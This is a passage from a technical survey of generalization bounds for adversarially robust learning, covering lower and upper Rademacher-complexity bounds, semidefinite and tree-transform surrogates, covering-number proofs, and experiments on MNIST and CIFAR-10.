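In each layer, the (2,1) norm is at most twice the spectral norm. Multiplying a layer by a positive number changes both norms by the same factor, so we can scale the layers to fit any spectral limits s₁, …, s_L whose product is r. If we also require each (2,1) norm to be at most 2sᵢ, the class still contains every linear function with weight norm up to r/2. The lower bound therefore holds for this smaller class with the same constant. The upper bound also applies to it, with R = 2L^(3/2)·r.

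Both bounds now apply to the same networks. If we increase the dimension d, we can hold everything else fixed, including the input length B, except that the width h must be at least d because of the input layer. The complexity then grows at most like log d without an attack and at least like √d under attack, so the conclusion of Yin and colleagues is right.

This conclusion is asymptotic, though, because the upper bound has such large constants. For three layers, 50,000 examples and d = 3,072, the lower bound with an attack exceeds the upper bound without one only if the perturbation is more than 100,000 times the length of the input.

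The 2018 bound gives a fairer comparison because its constants are small and it contains neither h nor d. With three layers and Frobenius norms that multiply to at most P, the same construction produces every linear function with weight norm up to P/(2√2). The complexity is then at least εP√d/(8√n) under attack and at most 3.04·PB/√n without one. The lower bound under attack exceeds the upper bound without one once the perturbation is about 24 times as long as the input, which requires about 60 million input coordinates when B = 10 and ε = 8/255.

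### What the linear functions can't show

The proof uses only networks that a linear classifier could reproduce. The theorem therefore holds for any depth and any data, but it has the same weaknesses as the linear theorem.

The main weakness is that the bound is for margins and not, as Yin and colleagues describe it, for the class of adversarial losses.

For the linear functions in the proof, a loss between 0 and 1 removes nearly all of the dimension term if it falls in a straight line across every margin in the class. Under the limit ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, a classifier with equal weights can have a worst-case margin of −εW√d or lower, while w = 0 has a margin of 0, so the slope of the loss can be at most 1/(εW√d). The attack adds at most εW√d/(2√n) to the complexity of the margins, and multiplying by the slope leaves at most 1/(2√n), which doesn't depend on d.

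A steeper loss must have flat parts, like the ramp. For linear functions under the ramp loss, the shell calculation from the previous section shows that the attack adds at most a term of order √(log d / n), so proving a √d lower bound for this loss would require nonlinear networks. In such networks the damage from the attack can differ between examples, whereas for a linear function it is the same for all of them. The theorem doesn't establish whether this difference is enough to bring back the √d.

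Adversarial training is also unlikely to produce the functions that give rise to the dimension term. These are linear functions with about the same absolute weight on every coordinate, and adversarial training favours them only when they raise the ordinary margins by more than the attack lowers them. The supremum includes them whether or not they fit the data.

Like the 2017 lower bound, this one lacks the upper bound's correction factor, so the true complexity under attack could be much larger than the theorem indicates.

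### A computable limit on the attack

An upper bound for networks is harder to prove because there is no formula like ε‖w‖₁ for the worst perturbation. Finding that perturbation means maximizing a non-concave function over a cube. Yin and colleagues avoid this maximization by using a computable surrogate loss that is never smaller than the worst-case loss. The surrogate comes from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) and applies to networks with one hidden layer.

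Let g(x) be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The attack succeeds if it makes g positive. For a network with one hidden layer,

g(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ρ(⟨aⱼ, x⟩),

where aⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron j and vⱼ is the difference between its two outgoing weights.

As the input moves in a straight line from x to x′, the change in g is the integral of its gradient along the way. No coordinate moves by more than ε, so

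g(x′) ≤ g(x) + ε · (largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient anywhere in the cube).

For a linear function, the gradient is the same everywhere, so this reduces to the exact formula. Taking the maximum over the whole cube matters for a network because some earlier defences made the gradient small only at the training points. The function then curved sharply nearby, and stronger attacks could exploit this.

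The gradient at any point is Σⱼ sⱼvⱼaⱼ, where sⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active and 0 if it isn't. Working out which combinations of active neurons occur inside the cube would be difficult. Raghunathan and colleagues instead allow each sⱼ to be any number between 0 and 1, which can only increase the maximum. By duality, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is its largest inner product with a vector t whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The problem is now to maximize

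Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ⟨aⱼ, t⟩

over s and t. It no longer involves x, but it is still hard. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

A well-known method for approximating MAXCUT also works here. We put the number 1, the coordinates of t and the values 2sⱼ − 1 into a vector z, whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. The sum above then equals ¼·zᵀQz, where the matrix Q contains only the network's weights. This expression depends on z only through the products of its entries, which form the matrix zzᵀ. That matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), and its diagonal entries are at most 1. Maximizing over all matrices with these two properties gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. Allowing more matrices cannot lower the maximum, so the result is still a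 valid upper bound on the damage.

For a given pair of classes, the result is a single number, the same for every input, to add to g(x). Raghunathan and colleagues also describe a simpler bound that depends explicitly on the dimension d: ε√d times the spectral norm of the first layer times ‖v‖₂. The semidefinite bound was tighter on all five networks they tested.

The surrogate can still be loose. The lower-bound proof uses a network that computes ⟨a, x⟩ with one neuron for a and one for −a. Exactly one of them is active whenever ⟨a, x⟩ ≠ 0, so the gradient is a and the attack can change the score by ε‖a‖₁. But the relaxation allows both neurons to be fully active at once, which doubles the gradient. The surrogate therefore overestimates the damage by at least a factor of 2 on the functions that produce the lower bound.

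Raghunathan and colleagues tested their bound on MNIST with 500 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1. They compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that takes repeated small steps to increase the loss and returns to the cube whenever a step leaves it. The worst-case error is at least the error PGD finds and at most the bound from the semidefinite program.

- A network trained to make the semidefinite bound small had a test error of 4.2% without an attack and about 15% under PGD. The bound guaranteed that no attack could push it above 35%.
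- A network trained against a different guarantee, based on linear programming, had an error of 22% under PGD. Its own method guaranteed at most 26%, but the semidefinite bound gave 93%.
- A network with ordinary adversarial training had an error of only about 11% under PGD, but the semidefinite bound was too loose to guarantee anything useful.

So the surrogate is informative mainly for networks trained to make it small. A later semidefinite method models the ReLU itself. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that this method is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions and explained why it is usually too conservative for several layers.

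### The margin bound with an ℓ1 limit

Yin and colleagues simplify the surrogate by using a single number τ for the whole network. They solve the semidefinite program for each class's outgoing weights and for the negatives of those weights, then set τ to the largest value times ε/2. This loosens the surrogate somewhat further, but makes the surrogate margin equal to the ordinary margin minus τ.

Let b₁ be a limit on the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights, and let b₂ be a limit on the (2,1) norm of the output layer. For a fixed γ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network within these limits and the spectral limits satisfies

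robust error ≤ (fraction of training examples with surrogate margin at most γ) + (2017 complexity term)/γ + 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

The 2017 term is the one for networks without an attack, and it contains d only in a logarithm. The attack term contains no d at all. (The printed theorem leaves out the factor 2 that the standard bound puts in front of the complexity. The 2017 term should be twice as large, but the attack term is correct, because the one-sided argument from the linear proof halves its complexity.)

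The attack term comes from the signed sum of the offsets, which equals τ times the sum of the random signs. The sum of the signs is typically about √n in size. The matrices in the semidefinite program have no entry larger than 1 in absolute value, so τ is at most ε/2 times the sum of the absolute values of Q's entries. The weights appear in Q four times, counting one block of sums, so τ ≤ 2εb₁b₂.

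As with linear classifiers, the bound can still depend on the dimension through the norm. Suppose 500 hidden neurons each have a weight vector of length 1, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Each vector has an ℓ1 norm of 28, so b₁ is 14,000. With ε = 0.1 and 60,000 training examples, the attack term is about 11·b₂/γ. If each neuron used only one pixel, b₁ would be 500 and the term would fall to about 0.4·b₂/γ. The limit b₁ is also stricter than the one in the 2018 theorem for ℓ1 norms, because it applies to the sum of the neurons' ℓ1 norms rather than only the largest in each layer.

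For this surrogate, a (2,1) limit on the first layer is enough to keep d out of the gap if the inputs have bounded length, so we don't need the ℓ1 limit. Since τ is the same for every example, the shell calculation also works here, with τ in place of ε‖w‖₁. It replaces the attack term with 1/√n and a logarithm of the number of shells. With bounded inputs, that number doesn't depend on d, because the surrogate loss is 1 on every input once τ exceeds the largest possible margin. This argument is not in the paper. A small ℓ1 norm still helps, because it keeps τ small and so leaves more training examples with a surrogate margin above γ.

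Xiao and colleagues instead object that a bound for a surrogate loss can't bound the robust generalization gap. The theorem compares the true robust error on new data with the surrogate error on the training data. For the adversarially trained network above, the surrogate error could be close to 1 while the true robust training error is small. The bound would then be valid but would give no information about the gap between training and test performance under attack.

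### Experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues ran three experiments, all on MNIST. They measured the generalization gap as accuracy on attacked training images minus accuracy on attacked test images.

In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize the ten digits. They used only 1,000 randomly chosen images to make the gap easier to see, and repeated each setting 10 times with new samples. They minimized the worst-case training loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and computed the attacks exactly. They plotted results for λ = 0, 0.001 and 0.002 and for ε up to 0.03. The gaps were between 5 and 35 percentage points and shrank as λ increased.

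This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. An ℓ1 penalty also reduces the complexity of the class when there is no attack, so it could narrow the gap even if the attack term didn't matter. And the plots show only the difference between the two accuracies, which would be zero if the penalty were strong enough to remove every weight.

The second experiment tested the effect of dimension directly, with λ = 0 and ε up to 0.015. Yin and colleagues shrank each 28 × 28 image to 14 × 14 by replacing each 2 × 2 block of pixels with a single pixel equal to the square root of the sum of the four squared values. They also enlarged each original image to 56 × 56 by replacing each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 block of pixels of value a/2. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of the image.

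| Dimension d | Image size | Pixel value in a flat area of original value a | Perturbation length ε√d at ε = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 14 × 14 | 2a | 0.21 |
| 784 | 28 × 28 | a | 0.42 |
| 3,136 | 56 × 56 | a/2 | 0.84 |

The gap grew with the dimension, as the theorem suggests. But ε stayed the same while the pixel values halved, so the attack on the largest images was twice as strong relative to the pixel values.

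For linear classifiers, this accounts for the whole difference between the two larger sizes. The attacker can shift all four copies of a pixel by ε in the same direction, which changes the scores as much as shifting the original pixel by 2ε. A classifier that gives the four copies equal weights is no more vulnerable than that, and unequal weights can't make it less vulnerable. Adversarial training on the enlarged images at size ε is therefore the same problem as training on the original images at size 2ε. If Yin and colleagues had halved ε along with the pixel values, the best achievable training loss would have been the same at both sizes.

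The same reasoning applies to the usual way of enlarging an image, which repeats each pixel at its original value. A classifier can divide each weight equally among the four copies, and an attack of size ε then does as much damage as before. The problem is therefore unchanged, even though the dimension is four times as large. The experiment shows that the gap grows with ε√d when the image's Euclidean norm stays fixed, which is the dependence in the bound. This result isn't evidence that images with more pixels are harder to learn robustly.

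The third experiment used a ReLU network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the full MNIST training set. Yin and colleagues trained and tested it with PGD, using ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.2 and penalties up to λ = 0.008. The gap again shrank as the ℓ1 penalty increased, but it was at most about 5 percentage points to begin with. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the measured accuracies can be too high. The margin bound doesn't cover this network, which has more than one hidden layer, and the experiment didn't vary the dimension.

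Later results on a harder dataset were less encouraging. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tried ℓ1 penalties of various strengths while training a residual network on CIFAR-10 against attacks of size 8/255. With the best penalty, the robust test error was 53.0% at the end of training and 48.6% at its lowest point. Training without a penalty and stopping early, at a point chosen with 1,000 held-out images, gave 46.9%. These results don't contradict the MNIST experiments, because Rice and colleagues measured the test error rather than the gap between training and test error. But they found that an ℓ1 penalty fully prevented test error from rising late in training only when it was so strong that the network fitted the data poorly.

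## 2020 to 2022: upper bounds for shallow networks and for surrogate losses

The lower bound of Yin and colleagues shows that an attack can make the complexity of a network's margins grow like √d. A guarantee about a trained network requires an upper bound, and theirs covers only networks with one hidden layer and replaces the worst-case loss with the semidefinite surrogate. Other researchers either bounded the true worst-case loss, at first only for very small networks, or analysed a simpler loss for deep networks.

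### Matching the weight norm to the attack

The linear theorem assumed an ℓ∞ attack. Awasthi and colleagues extend it to attacks that change the input by up to ε in any ℓr norm. The best attack then lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of w. If the weights satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W, this dual norm is at most W·D, where

D = max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)).

The earlier proof still works with D in place of d^(1/q). Before any loss is applied, the attack adds at most εWD/(2√n) to the complexity, and the total complexity is at least εWD/(2√2·√n).

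| Attack | D if ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | D if ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | D if ‖w‖∞ ≤ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | √d | d |

The dimension factor disappears exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, so Awasthi and colleagues recommend penalizing the weights in a norm that meets this condition. As with the ℓ1 limit, this helps only if good classifiers are small in that norm. The attacks in the rows also differ greatly in strength, since an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can have Euclidean length ε√d.

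### A single ReLU

The next step is one neuron with output max(⟨w, x⟩, 0). Under an ℓ∞ attack its worst-case margin is

y · max(⟨w, x⟩ − εy‖w‖₁, 0).

If a positive example has no coordinate larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can move it to zero, where every such neuron outputs 0. The upper bound of Awasthi and colleagues excludes these examples and otherwise matches the linear bound.

Their lower bound depends on the data. For any weight vector s with ‖s‖_p = 1, the complexity is at least W/(2√2·n) times the square root of the sum of the squared worst-case margins of the neuron with weights s. One example is image data with p = 2 and every weight in s equal to 1/√d. Pixel values are never negative, so neither is the neuron's output before the attack, and on every negative example the attack raises that output by ε√d. If half the examples are negative, the complexity is at least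 εW√(d/n)/4, which again grows with √d.

But this bound needs only two functions, the neuron with weights Ws and the function that always outputs 0. After we apply a loss with values between 0 and 1, a class of any two functions has complexity at most 1/(2√n), whatever the dimension. As in the linear case, the √d comes from the size of the scores, and we can infer little from it about the losses.

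### One hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues then bound the true worst-case margins of networks with h hidden neurons,

f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ ρ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

where the absolute values of the output weights uⱼ sum to at most Λ and every ‖wⱼ‖_p is at most W. The activation ρ can be any 1-Lipschitz function with ρ(0) = 0. If every input has an ℓr norm of at most B_r, then

Rad(F̃) ≤ WΛD(B_r + ε)/√n · (1 + √(d(h + 1) ln 36)).

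The factor D is the same as in the linear case. The right choice of p removes it, but none removes the √(dh) in the last factor. For an ℓ∞ attack and Euclidean limits on the weights, the product of D and √(dh) is d√h.

The product d(h + 1) is close to the number of weights in the network, so this bound is nearly as weak as one based on counting parameters. For MNIST with d = 784 and h = 500, the last factor is about 1,190. The absolute value of any worst-case margin is at most WΛD(B_r + ε), and so is the complexity. The theorem improves on this trivial limit only when √n is above 1,190, which takes about 1.4 million examples, while MNIST has 60,000.

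To get a better bound, Awasthi and colleagues study the worst perturbation. For ReLU networks, there is a worst perturbation of norm ε if the input's norm is at least ε or if h < d. For Euclidean attacks, they also derive a formula for it that depends on which neurons have positive, zero and negative inputs at the attacked point. This lets them analyse examples with the same pattern of signs together. The resulting bound replaces the last factor with C√Π, where Π is the largest number of groups that the patterns can split the sample into, and C is the number of ways they can split it.

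Neither d nor h appears in C√Π, but the result is far from a usable guarantee. Awasthi and colleagues argue that Π is at most h^(O(1/ε²)) under further assumptions. This limit grows as the attack gets weaker, even though the complexity should then approach its value without an attack. Their main text gives no limit on C, which multiplies the whole bound. The theorem also requires 1 < r < ∞, which excludes ℓ∞ attacks.

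### A separate perturbation for every path

Khim and Loh had already handled deep networks in 2018 by assuming an attacker stronger than a real one. A real attacker chooses one perturbation for the whole network, but in their tree transform the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each path from the input to the output. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each has four paths, so this attacker can choose four perturbations.

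This makes the worst case easy to find. The activations never decrease, so along a given path the attacker only needs to know whether raising the first neuron's input raises or lowers the margin, which the signs of the later weights and the label determine. An ℓ∞ attack then moves the input to a first-layer neuron with weights a by exactly ε‖a‖₁ in the harmful direction. It is enough to compute a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, layer by layer, without building the tree. Researchers who work on certified defences call this calculation interval bound propagation.

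Since the attacker could still choose the same perturbation for every path, the transformed margin is never larger than the true worst-case margin. Its complexity is also within reach of the peeling method of Golowich and colleagues. Let F₁ be the limit on the first layer's Frobenius norm, M₁ the limit on the ℓ1 norm of each of its rows, and K the product of the corresponding ℓ1 limits for the other layers. Before the loss is applied, the transformed class has a complexity of at most

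K(F₁B + εM₁) · (√(2 ln 2 · (L − 1)) + 1)/√n.

The bound does not depend explicitly on d or h. But as in the linear case, M₁ can be √d times the Euclidean length of a row, so an ℓ∞ attack reintroduces a factor of √d unless the rows are nearly sparse.

The drawback is that the training term now uses the transformed margins. How much this loosens the bound varies a lot between networks. The transform is exact for the networks in the lower-bound proof, which compute ⟨a, x⟩ from a neuron with weights a and one with weights −a. A single perturbation can lower the first neuron's input and raise the second's at once.

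Suppose that both neurons have the same weights a, with output weights 1 and −1. The network always outputs 0, so no attack can change its output. But the tree transform lowers one neuron's output and raises the other's, which reduces the margin of a positive example with ⟨a, x⟩ > ε‖a‖₁ by 2ε‖a‖₁. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, point out that this looseness can grow exponentially with depth, which can make the bound vacuous for deep networks.

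### Bounds for a named attack

The other kind of surrogate replaces the worst perturbation with the one a particular algorithm finds. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss at the original input and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. FGSM takes only one step, so the analysis no longer involves a maximum over perturbations.

*Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks* (Gao and Wang, 2021) studies deep networks under the FGSM attack, with limits on the spectral norm and rank of each weight matrix. Gao's *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models* explains that such a network is a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of a few variables. Golowich and colleagues used the same idea with a rank-one layer. Gao and Wang's bound doesn't depend on depth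 and depends less on width than earlier bounds. They also prove that the complexity is larger under FGSM than without an attack. In their experiments on synthetic data, depth didn't matter when the matrices had low rank, as the bound predicts.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, analyse three attacks that measure perturbations in Euclidean length:

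- The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step of length ε along the gradient.
- The projected gradient method (PGM) is the Euclidean version of PGD, the multi-step attack from the previous section.
- Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM) subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the perturbation, in place of a fixed limit.

Farnia and colleagues prove their bound by extending the PAC-Bayesian bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. This method adds random noise to the weights, and under attack the noise also changes the gradient and so moves the attacked input. To limit this movement, they assume a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU because its gradient jumps. They also assume that the gradient of the loss has length at least κ at every input within ε of the data, because noise can easily change the direction of a very short gradient.

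For FGM, the main term of the earlier bound changes in two ways. The input length B becomes B + ε, and the whole term is multiplied by

1 + (ε/κ) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · (s₁ + s₁s₂ + … + s₁s₂⋯s_L),

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. No factor of √d comes from the attack, since both lengths are Euclidean. The bound does keep the earlier √h, and h is at least d if it includes the input layer.

The new factor can be large even for a weak attack. The gradient's length is at most the product of the spectral norms, so κ is too. Farnia and colleagues use an attack size of ε = 2.44 on CIFAR-10, which is only 5% of the average length of an input. With three layers of spectral norm 1, the factor is then at least 1 + 3 × 2.44, or about 8.3. For PGM with their 15 steps, the corresponding factor is at least about 23,000, because small changes to the perturbation can grow at every step. The true worst-case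 loss of a linear classifier doesn't have this problem, which suggests that bounding a gap by following an algorithm's steps gives a loose bound.

Spectral normalization, the regularizer that Farnia and colleagues draw from this theory, worked well in practice. It rescales a layer whenever its spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, it raised test accuracy by 9 percentage points under FGM, 11 under PGM and 4 under WRM. Test accuracy rose in almost all of the 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method tested. Adversarial training alone only slightly delayed the fitting of random labels, whereas spectral normalization made them hard to fit at all. Because Farnia and colleagues chose the limit by validation accuracy, these results are good evidence for controlling spectral norms but not for the particular form of the bound.

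### Which surrogates certify robust error

Xiao and colleagues group the semidefinite, tree-transform and FGSM losses together and conclude that none of them can bound the robust generalization gap. That conclusion is too strong for the semidefinite and tree-transform losses.

Write R̃ and R̃ₙ for the robust risk on new data and on the training set, and R̂ₙ for the surrogate risk on the training set. If the surrogate loss is never smaller than the worst-case loss, the standard bound for the surrogate limits R̃ as well. Subtracting R̃ₙ from both sides gives

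R̃(f) − R̃ₙ(f) ≤ [R̂ₙ(f) − R̃ₙ(f)] + 2 Rad(surrogate losses) + confidence term.

This gives a bound on the robust gap, with an additional term in brackets for how much the surrogate overestimates the training loss. We can bound this term in practice, because any real attack on the training set gives a loss no larger than R̃ₙ. The surrogate loss minus the loss under PGD is therefore an upper bound on the bracketed term.

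The objection that the complexity term is not enough on its own still holds. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, like the MNIST one in the previous section, the bracketed term can be close to 1, in which case the inequality is true but gives no useful bound.

For FGSM, the conclusion of Xiao and colleagues holds. FGSM picks one of the allowed perturbations, so its loss is never larger than the worst-case (robust) loss, and a small FGSM loss on new data does not limit how large the robust loss can be. Suppose a network is fully robust around its training examples, but every new example has a small region nearby that the network gets wrong and FGSM misses. The generalization gap is then 0 under FGSM but 1 under the robust loss.

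| Loss | Compared with the worst-case loss | Certifies robust error | Bounds the robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite, tree transform | never smaller | yes | yes, with the bracket added |
| FGSM, FGM, PGM | never larger | no | no |
| WRM | can be either, since perturbations have no fixed limit | no | no |

The usual conversion from Euclidean to ℓ∞ guarantees doesn't work for the bounds against specific attacks either, because a guarantee against FGM covers only the one perturbation that FGM finds in the Euclidean ball.

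### Covering the set of perturbations

Mustafa and colleagues bound the true worst-case loss for networks of any depth. The obstacle was that the attacked inputs change with the network, so they track all the perturbations at once. Xiao and colleagues also bounded this loss in the same year, using a different method.

If two networks' losses on an example differ by at most t at every allowed perturbation, their maximum losses also differ by at most t, even if the maxima occur at different perturbations. A cover that approximates the loss to within t at every allowed perturbation therefore also approximates the maximum loss to within t.

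A record has infinitely many entries, so the next step is to replace the cube of perturbations with a grid. If the loss changes by at most λ times the ℓ∞ distance between two perturbations, and every perturbation is within t/(2λ) of a grid point, then moving to the nearest grid point changes the loss by at most t/2. This leaves t/2 for the error of the cover. Pairing every training example with every grid point gives a larger sample that is the same for every network. Standard covering bounds apply to this sample, as long as they control the largest error on it instead of the average.

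The larger sample is enormous. A grid in d dimensions needs about (2ελ/t)^d points. Fortunately, the logarithm of the covering number depends on the sample size only through another logarithm, which turns the exponent d into a factor of d. Taking the square root in Dudley's integral leaves √d. For the ramp loss, the resulting bound on the robust gap has a main term proportional to

L(B + ε√d)/(γ√n) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · √(Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_F²/sᵢ²) · √(d ln(6ελn/γ)) · ln n,

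leaving out some smaller quantities inside the logarithm. (For the last layer, sᵢ is the largest row length.) Apart from the norms, h appears only inside the logarithm, and so does the number of classes.

The upper bound contains two factors of √d. The familiar one, in B + ε√d, comes from measuring an ℓ∞ attack in Euclidean length. The other comes from the grid and remains under a Euclidean attack, for which the linear theorem has no dimension factor. If the input length stays fixed as d increases, the upper bound grows like d, compared with √d for the lower bound.

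For d = 3,072, n = 50,000, ε = 8/255 and λ/γ = 1, the square root that contains d is about 170, whereas the corresponding factor without an attack would be about 5. The attack therefore makes the bound more than 30 times as large, although for ordinary images it adds only a few per cent to the length of the input. The choice of λ hardly matters, because multiplying it by 100 would only raise 170 to about 205.

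Mustafa and colleagues also prove a faster rate for a smooth version of the ramp loss. If the robust training loss is zero, the gap falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The new term is essentially the square of the old one, so the dimension factor is also squared, and the faster rate helps only when the old term is below 1.

The method also works for attacks other than ℓp perturbations, which helps check where the second √d comes from. Mustafa and colleagues consider an attacker who chooses a 2 × 2 matrix to rotate or shear an image. This can change individual pixels completely, but the set of perturbations has only four dimensions. The exponent in the size of the grid therefore changes from d to 4, and the bound depends on the number of pixels only through logarithms and the length of the image.

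*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) removes the grid by requiring a cover that is accurate at every possible input. Such a cover also works for the worst-case loss under any attack that stays within the input space, whereas an ordinary cover, which only has to be accurate on average over some distribution, generally does not.

The grid covers the d directions of attack as if a network could respond to each of them independently. This is unnecessary for linear classifiers, whose response to the worst perturbation is the single number ε‖w‖₁. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier linear bounds avoid the second √d for this reason. They expect that analyzing the interaction between network and attack more closely could reduce it for other models too. For example, if the first layer maps the input to d′ < d dimensions, the attacker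 can only affect those d′ values, so the bound should depend on d′ instead of d.

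## 2022 to 2026: upper bounds for deep networks, and where the dimension term went

The upper bound of Mustafa and colleagues contains √d twice, once in the length of the perturbation, ε√d, and once because the proof places a grid over all d directions of attack. Xiao and colleagues, whose paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in June 2026, avoided the grid by approximating the network's weights instead. Papers from 2023 and 2024 brought the bounds under attack close to those without an attack. All of these results still depend on the dimension, but the 2024 bound does so only through logarithms and the norms of the inputs and weights.

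### Why the earlier proofs fail under attack

Peeling and covering proofs both work through a network one layer at a time, treating the inputs to the current layer as fixed.

An attack breaks both procedures because the worst perturbation depends on all the weights. For example, suppose a network with one input coordinate computes v·ρ(x), and a positive example has x > ε. The attacker lowers the margin by decreasing x if v = 1 and by increasing x if v = −1. Peeling off the last layer leaves ρ(x), for which the worst perturbation is always a decrease. The adversarial complexity of the shallower network therefore refers to different inputs from the ones the full network receives, so the recursion fails at its first step.

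Under attack, the inputs to the first layer depend on later layers that a covering proof hasn't approximated yet. Even without recursion over the layers, checking that one network approximates another means comparing their losses at different inputs, because the attack chooses a separate input against each network.

### Comparing two worst cases at one input

Xiao and colleagues solve the comparison problem with a short lemma. Fix an example (x, y), and write ℓ_f(x′) for the loss of network f at an allowed input x′. Let x_f be the worst allowed input for f and x_g the worst one for another network g. Then there is an allowed input x̄ with

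|ℓ_f(x_f) − ℓ_g(x_g)| ≤ |ℓ_f(x̄) − ℓ_g(x̄)|.

So the two worst-case losses differ by no more than the ordinary losses do at x̄.

To prove this, suppose f has the larger worst-case loss, and take x̄ = x_f. Since x_g is the worst input for g, the loss of g at x_f is at most its loss at x_g. Replacing ℓ_g(x_g) with ℓ_g(x_f) therefore subtracts less, and

0 ≤ ℓ_f(x_f) − ℓ_g(x_g) ≤ ℓ_f(x_f) − ℓ_g(x_f).

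If g has the larger worst-case loss, the same argument works with x̄ = x_g.

The choice between x_f and x_g matters, as these made-up losses show:

| Network | Loss at x_f | Loss at x_g |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| g | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The worst-case losses are 0.9 and 0.5, which differ by 0.4. The ordinary losses differ by 0.7 at x_f, which is large enough to satisfy the lemma, but by only 0.1 at x_g, which is too small.

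Xiao and colleagues call x̄ an intermediate adversarial example. The lemma holds for any attack as long as a worst input exists, even if we don't know what the worst perturbation looks like. But x̄ changes with the pair of networks, so a covering proof still has to bound the difference between them at every input the attacker could reach.

### Covering the weights

Xiao and colleagues get this control from the weights. If two weight matrices are close, their layers give similar outputs on every input of a given length, including any an attacker might choose.

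Suppose we replace a network's weight matrices one at a time, with the j-th replacement within t_j of the original in Frobenius norm. The j-th replacement changes the output by at most t_j times the product of the other layers' norm limits times the length of the attacked input. The total error is at most the sum of these bounds. The proof then covers each layer's ball of matrices separately. For a layer with N weights, a ball of radius F has a cover at scale t with at most (3F/t)^N elements, and the logarithm of this bound is proportional to N.

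Let N now be the total number of weights, P the product of the Frobenius limits, and B_∞ the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. For an ℓ∞ attack and a κ-Lipschitz loss, Dudley's integral gives

Rad(ℓ̃∘F) ≤ 24κ · P · √d(B_∞ + ε) · √(N ln(3L)) / √n.

This is the complexity with the loss applied, as the standard bound requires. For Euclidean attacks, √d(B_∞ + ε) becomes B + ε.

A second theorem limits the ℓ1 norm of each neuron's incoming weights, as Golowich and colleagues did without an attack. With K as the product of these limits over the layers,

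Rad(ℓ̃∘F) ≤ 24κ · K · (B_∞ + ε) · √(N ln(3L)) / √n.

(The printed theorem leaves out κ.) The factor √d in front of the input size is gone, but both bounds contain √N. N includes d weights for every neuron in the first layer, so both bounds still grow at least as fast as √d.

For the toy network, let d = 784, ε = 0.1 and h = 1,000, which gives about 1.8 million weights. The proof of the Frobenius theorem uses only the Euclidean length of the attacked inputs, which is at most B + ε√d = 10 + 2.8 = 12.8. With γ = 10, the complexity is then at most about 13,600. Without an attack, the same theorem gives about 10,600 and the 2018 bound gives 0.68. The difference between 10,600 and 0.68 comes mostly from counting weights. The attack raises the Frobenius bound by only 28%, because it makes the inputs longer.

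Xiao and colleagues describe their size factor, h√(L ln L), as comparable to the 2017 bound's correction factor, which lies between L^(3/2) and L^(3/2)·h. The comparison is fair for matrices like the identity, where the 2017 factor is near its maximum. When a few neurons hold most of the weight, the 2017 factor is much smaller, while √N stays the same. The 2017 bound also multiplies spectral norms, which can be far smaller than Frobenius norms.

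The same cover gives a smaller bound for the ramp loss, using a calculation that isn't in the paper. The theorem integrates over scales up to the largest difference in loss that the norms allow, which is proportional to P. But ramp losses never differ by more than 1, so we can stop the integral at ½. With B̃ as the largest length of an attacked input, this gives

Rad(ℓ̃∘F) ≤ 6 √( N (1 + ln(6LPB̃/γ)) / n ).

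For the toy network, the bound is about 102 under attack and 100 without one. The attack raises it by less than 2% because the norms and the length of the perturbation now appear only inside a logarithm. The rest of the bound is essentially a parameter count, which is as uninformative as parameter counts were before 2017.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some activation and some dataset, the complexity of the worst-case margins, before the loss, is at least a constant times

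P · √d(B_∞ + ε)/√n

under an ℓ∞ attack. (The printed statement omits √d, but the proof keeps it.) They use the identity activation, which makes the network linear, and inputs whose coordinates are all equal. Such inputs have length B = √d·B_∞, so the expression equals P(B + ε√d)/√n, which is the form of the 2019 lower bound. It matches the Frobenius upper bound except for the factor √(N ln(3L)). Like the 2019 result, it concerns linear functions before a bounded loss, and so has the same limits.

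### A PAC-Bayesian bound without the gradient assumption

Farnia and colleagues added noise to the weights to prove a bound for specific attacks, but they had to assume that the gradient of the loss is never very small. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) removed this assumption.

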